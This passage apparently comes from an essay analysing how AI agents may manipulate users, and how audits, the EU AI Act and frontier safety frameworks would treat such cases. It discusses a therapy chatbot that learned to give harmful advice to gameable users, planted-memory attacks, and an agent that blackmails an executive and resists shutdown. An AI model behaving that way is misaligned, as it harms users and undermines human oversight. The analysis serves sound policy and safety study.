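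In the switching example, the agent's knowledge of its user and of its own position may both be harmless until the user asks about a rival assistant. A company that tested theory of mind with stories and self-preservation with threats of shutdown might never ask its agent about a rival, and so might miss the risk.

Ding and colleagues combine the models in another way, without using the term "self-model". Their agent would predict how the person will respond to each possible action and learn from experience which timing and intensity work. It would therefore have a model of its own effect on her, which is one of the kinds of self-knowledge that premise 3 requires. The agent needs this knowledge to help her, but it could also use it to manipulate her if its objective were to keep her engaged.

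Li and colleagues suggest assessing each kind of awareness separately, which is more useful than asking whether an agent has a self-model at all. They think it is largely beneficial for a system to know the limits of its knowledge. For example, an agent that knows it is bad at tax law can tell its user to consult an accountant. But they think it can also be dangerous for a system to know how to achieve its goals strategically.

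None of the seven gives a reliable way to separate helpful adaptation from manipulation. Street lists such a framework as future research. Ding and colleagues propose asking whether the influence is transparent and reversible, whether the user endorses it, and whose interests it serves. A reminder that serves the user's stated goal would pass, but a personalised prompt to buy more would not. However, her endorsement is weak evidence if the agent has changed what she wants, as in Carroll and colleagues' example, where Alice ends up content with fast food. Asking for her consent beforehand would help if she can foresee how the agent might change her.

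### From a category to a test

Galdon Clavell and colleagues, who work for the auditing firm Eticas, argue that naming a risk is the easy part of an audit. Their taxonomy separates each risk from the mechanisms that produce it. For example, a model can leak personal data from what someone typed into it or from its training data, and each mechanism needs its own test. The same distinction applies to bad investment advice, which could come from a sponsor, a planted note or a tendency to agree with the user. The user might lose the same amount in each case, but an auditor who tested only for sponsorship would miss the other causes.

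Eticas also grades a system by its worst result rather than its average. In a published benchmark, an early version of GPT-4 revealed email addresses in 0% of trials when the prompt contained no example of such a leak, 51% when it contained one, and 84% when it contained three. The average is 45%, but Eticas bases its grade on the 84%.

This rule would help reveal harm to gameable users. Suppose a chatbot gives harmful advice to 90% of gameable users and to nobody else. If 2% of users are gameable, the overall rate is only 1.8%, which a company might dismiss as noise. An auditor who graded the worst-affected group would see 90%. Ding and colleagues similarly argue that good average performance should not make up for severe failures in autonomy, consent or dependency. But the auditor has to know which users to group together, and a chatbot may have learned to recognise gameable users by something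 as arbitrary as a favourite colour.

Eticas has shown its full grading thresholds for only one risk and keeps the rest for its own audits. Other auditors can reuse the firm's published categories, but they can't check most of its grades.

### The EU's bans on manipulation

Galdon Clavell and colleagues point out that the major AI regulations predate agents as a product. The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Article 5 bans some uses of AI outright, and its bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerabilities have applied since February 2025.

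Article 5(1)(a) covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The techniques must have the aim or effect of materially distorting a person's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The person must also take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation. It also requires materially distorted behaviour and actual or reasonably likely significant harm, but not a manipulative technique.

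The therapy chatbot is the most likely of the four cases to fall under these bans. Nobody intended it to manipulate anyone, but an effect on behaviour can be enough. In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission accepts that a system can learn manipulative techniques in training without its provider intending this. The harm could also be significant, since the pharmacist the chatbot encouraged to take medicine from work could lose her job. It would be harder to prove that she would have decided differently without the chatbot, because she was already tempted. Article 5(1)(b) protects a gullible user only if his gullibility results from his age, a disability or his circumstances.

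The bans would usually not cover a chatbot that agrees with a user because of what it has stored in memory. Repeating a user's mistake because its notes are incomplete is unlikely to count as a purposefully manipulative technique, and most such mistakes do little damage. A delusional spiral can do serious harm, but for a ban to apply, someone would still have to show that the chatbot had manipulated the user or exploited a listed vulnerability.

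It is hard to decide whom to hold responsible for a planted memory. The stranger who sends the email neither supplies nor runs the agent, so laws against fraud and computer intrusion seem to fit him better than the Act does. According to the Act's preamble, it may not be possible to assume an intention to distort behaviour when the distortion comes from outside factors that the provider or deployer could not control or reasonably foresee. Providers will find it harder to call these attacks unforeseeable now that researchers have published them.

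*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* describes a wider version of this problem. The Act assigns duties to roles such as provider, deployer and importer, but one company may supply an agent's model, another its memory and a third its tools. When the agent gives harmful advice, it may be unclear which company controlled the step that went wrong.

It is also unclear whether Article 5(1) prohibits the blackmail. Article 5(1)(a) names manipulation and deception but not coercion, and an open threat doesn't obviously impair the executive's ability to make an informed decision. A court might read "manipulative" broadly enough to include a threat. However, an affair is not an obvious example of the social or economic vulnerability that Article 5(1)(b) covers.

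The requirement of significant harm also excludes many smaller harms. If an agent hides a rival's lower price and its user overpays by a few euros a month, she has probably not suffered significant harm, even if a million other users overpay too. Article 5 probably doesn't cover such practices, though consumer protection law may.

### Harmful manipulation by the most capable models

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable models and lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers must always assess. The code defines this as using persuasion, deception or personalised targeting to strategically distort the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. It gives particular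 attention to long exchanges and to influence that people can't reasonably detect.

Personalised targeting describes the therapy chatbot well, but whether gameable users count as a large population depends on the product. If a chatbot has a billion users and 2% are gameable, it could target 20 million people. The blackmail might qualify if the executive's decisions affect many others. An agent that resists shutdown also falls under the code's separate risk of loss of control. A single planted memory would be too small to qualify. Memory-driven agreement isn't strategic, and it may arise from software that another company has added to the model.

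Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* is the company's policy for dangerous capabilities. The September 2025 version added a threshold for harmful manipulation. A model reaches it if it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in certain high-stakes settings over the course of its interactions, and if this could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale. The framework treats this as a misuse risk, so it mainly covers people who would use the model to manipulate others. A separate part, on instrumental reasoning, covers models that might undermine human control.

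The threshold would not directly cover any of the four cases, because it applies to what a model can do on a large scale, not to whether a particular product harms its users. The blackmailing agent would belong mainly under instrumental reasoning. The attacker who plants a memory misuses an agent, but doesn't need an unusually persuasive one, since the user already trusts it. The therapy chatbot started as a model with only eight billion parameters, which is unlikely to reach a threshold for severe harm, but it still learned which users would reward it for bad advice.
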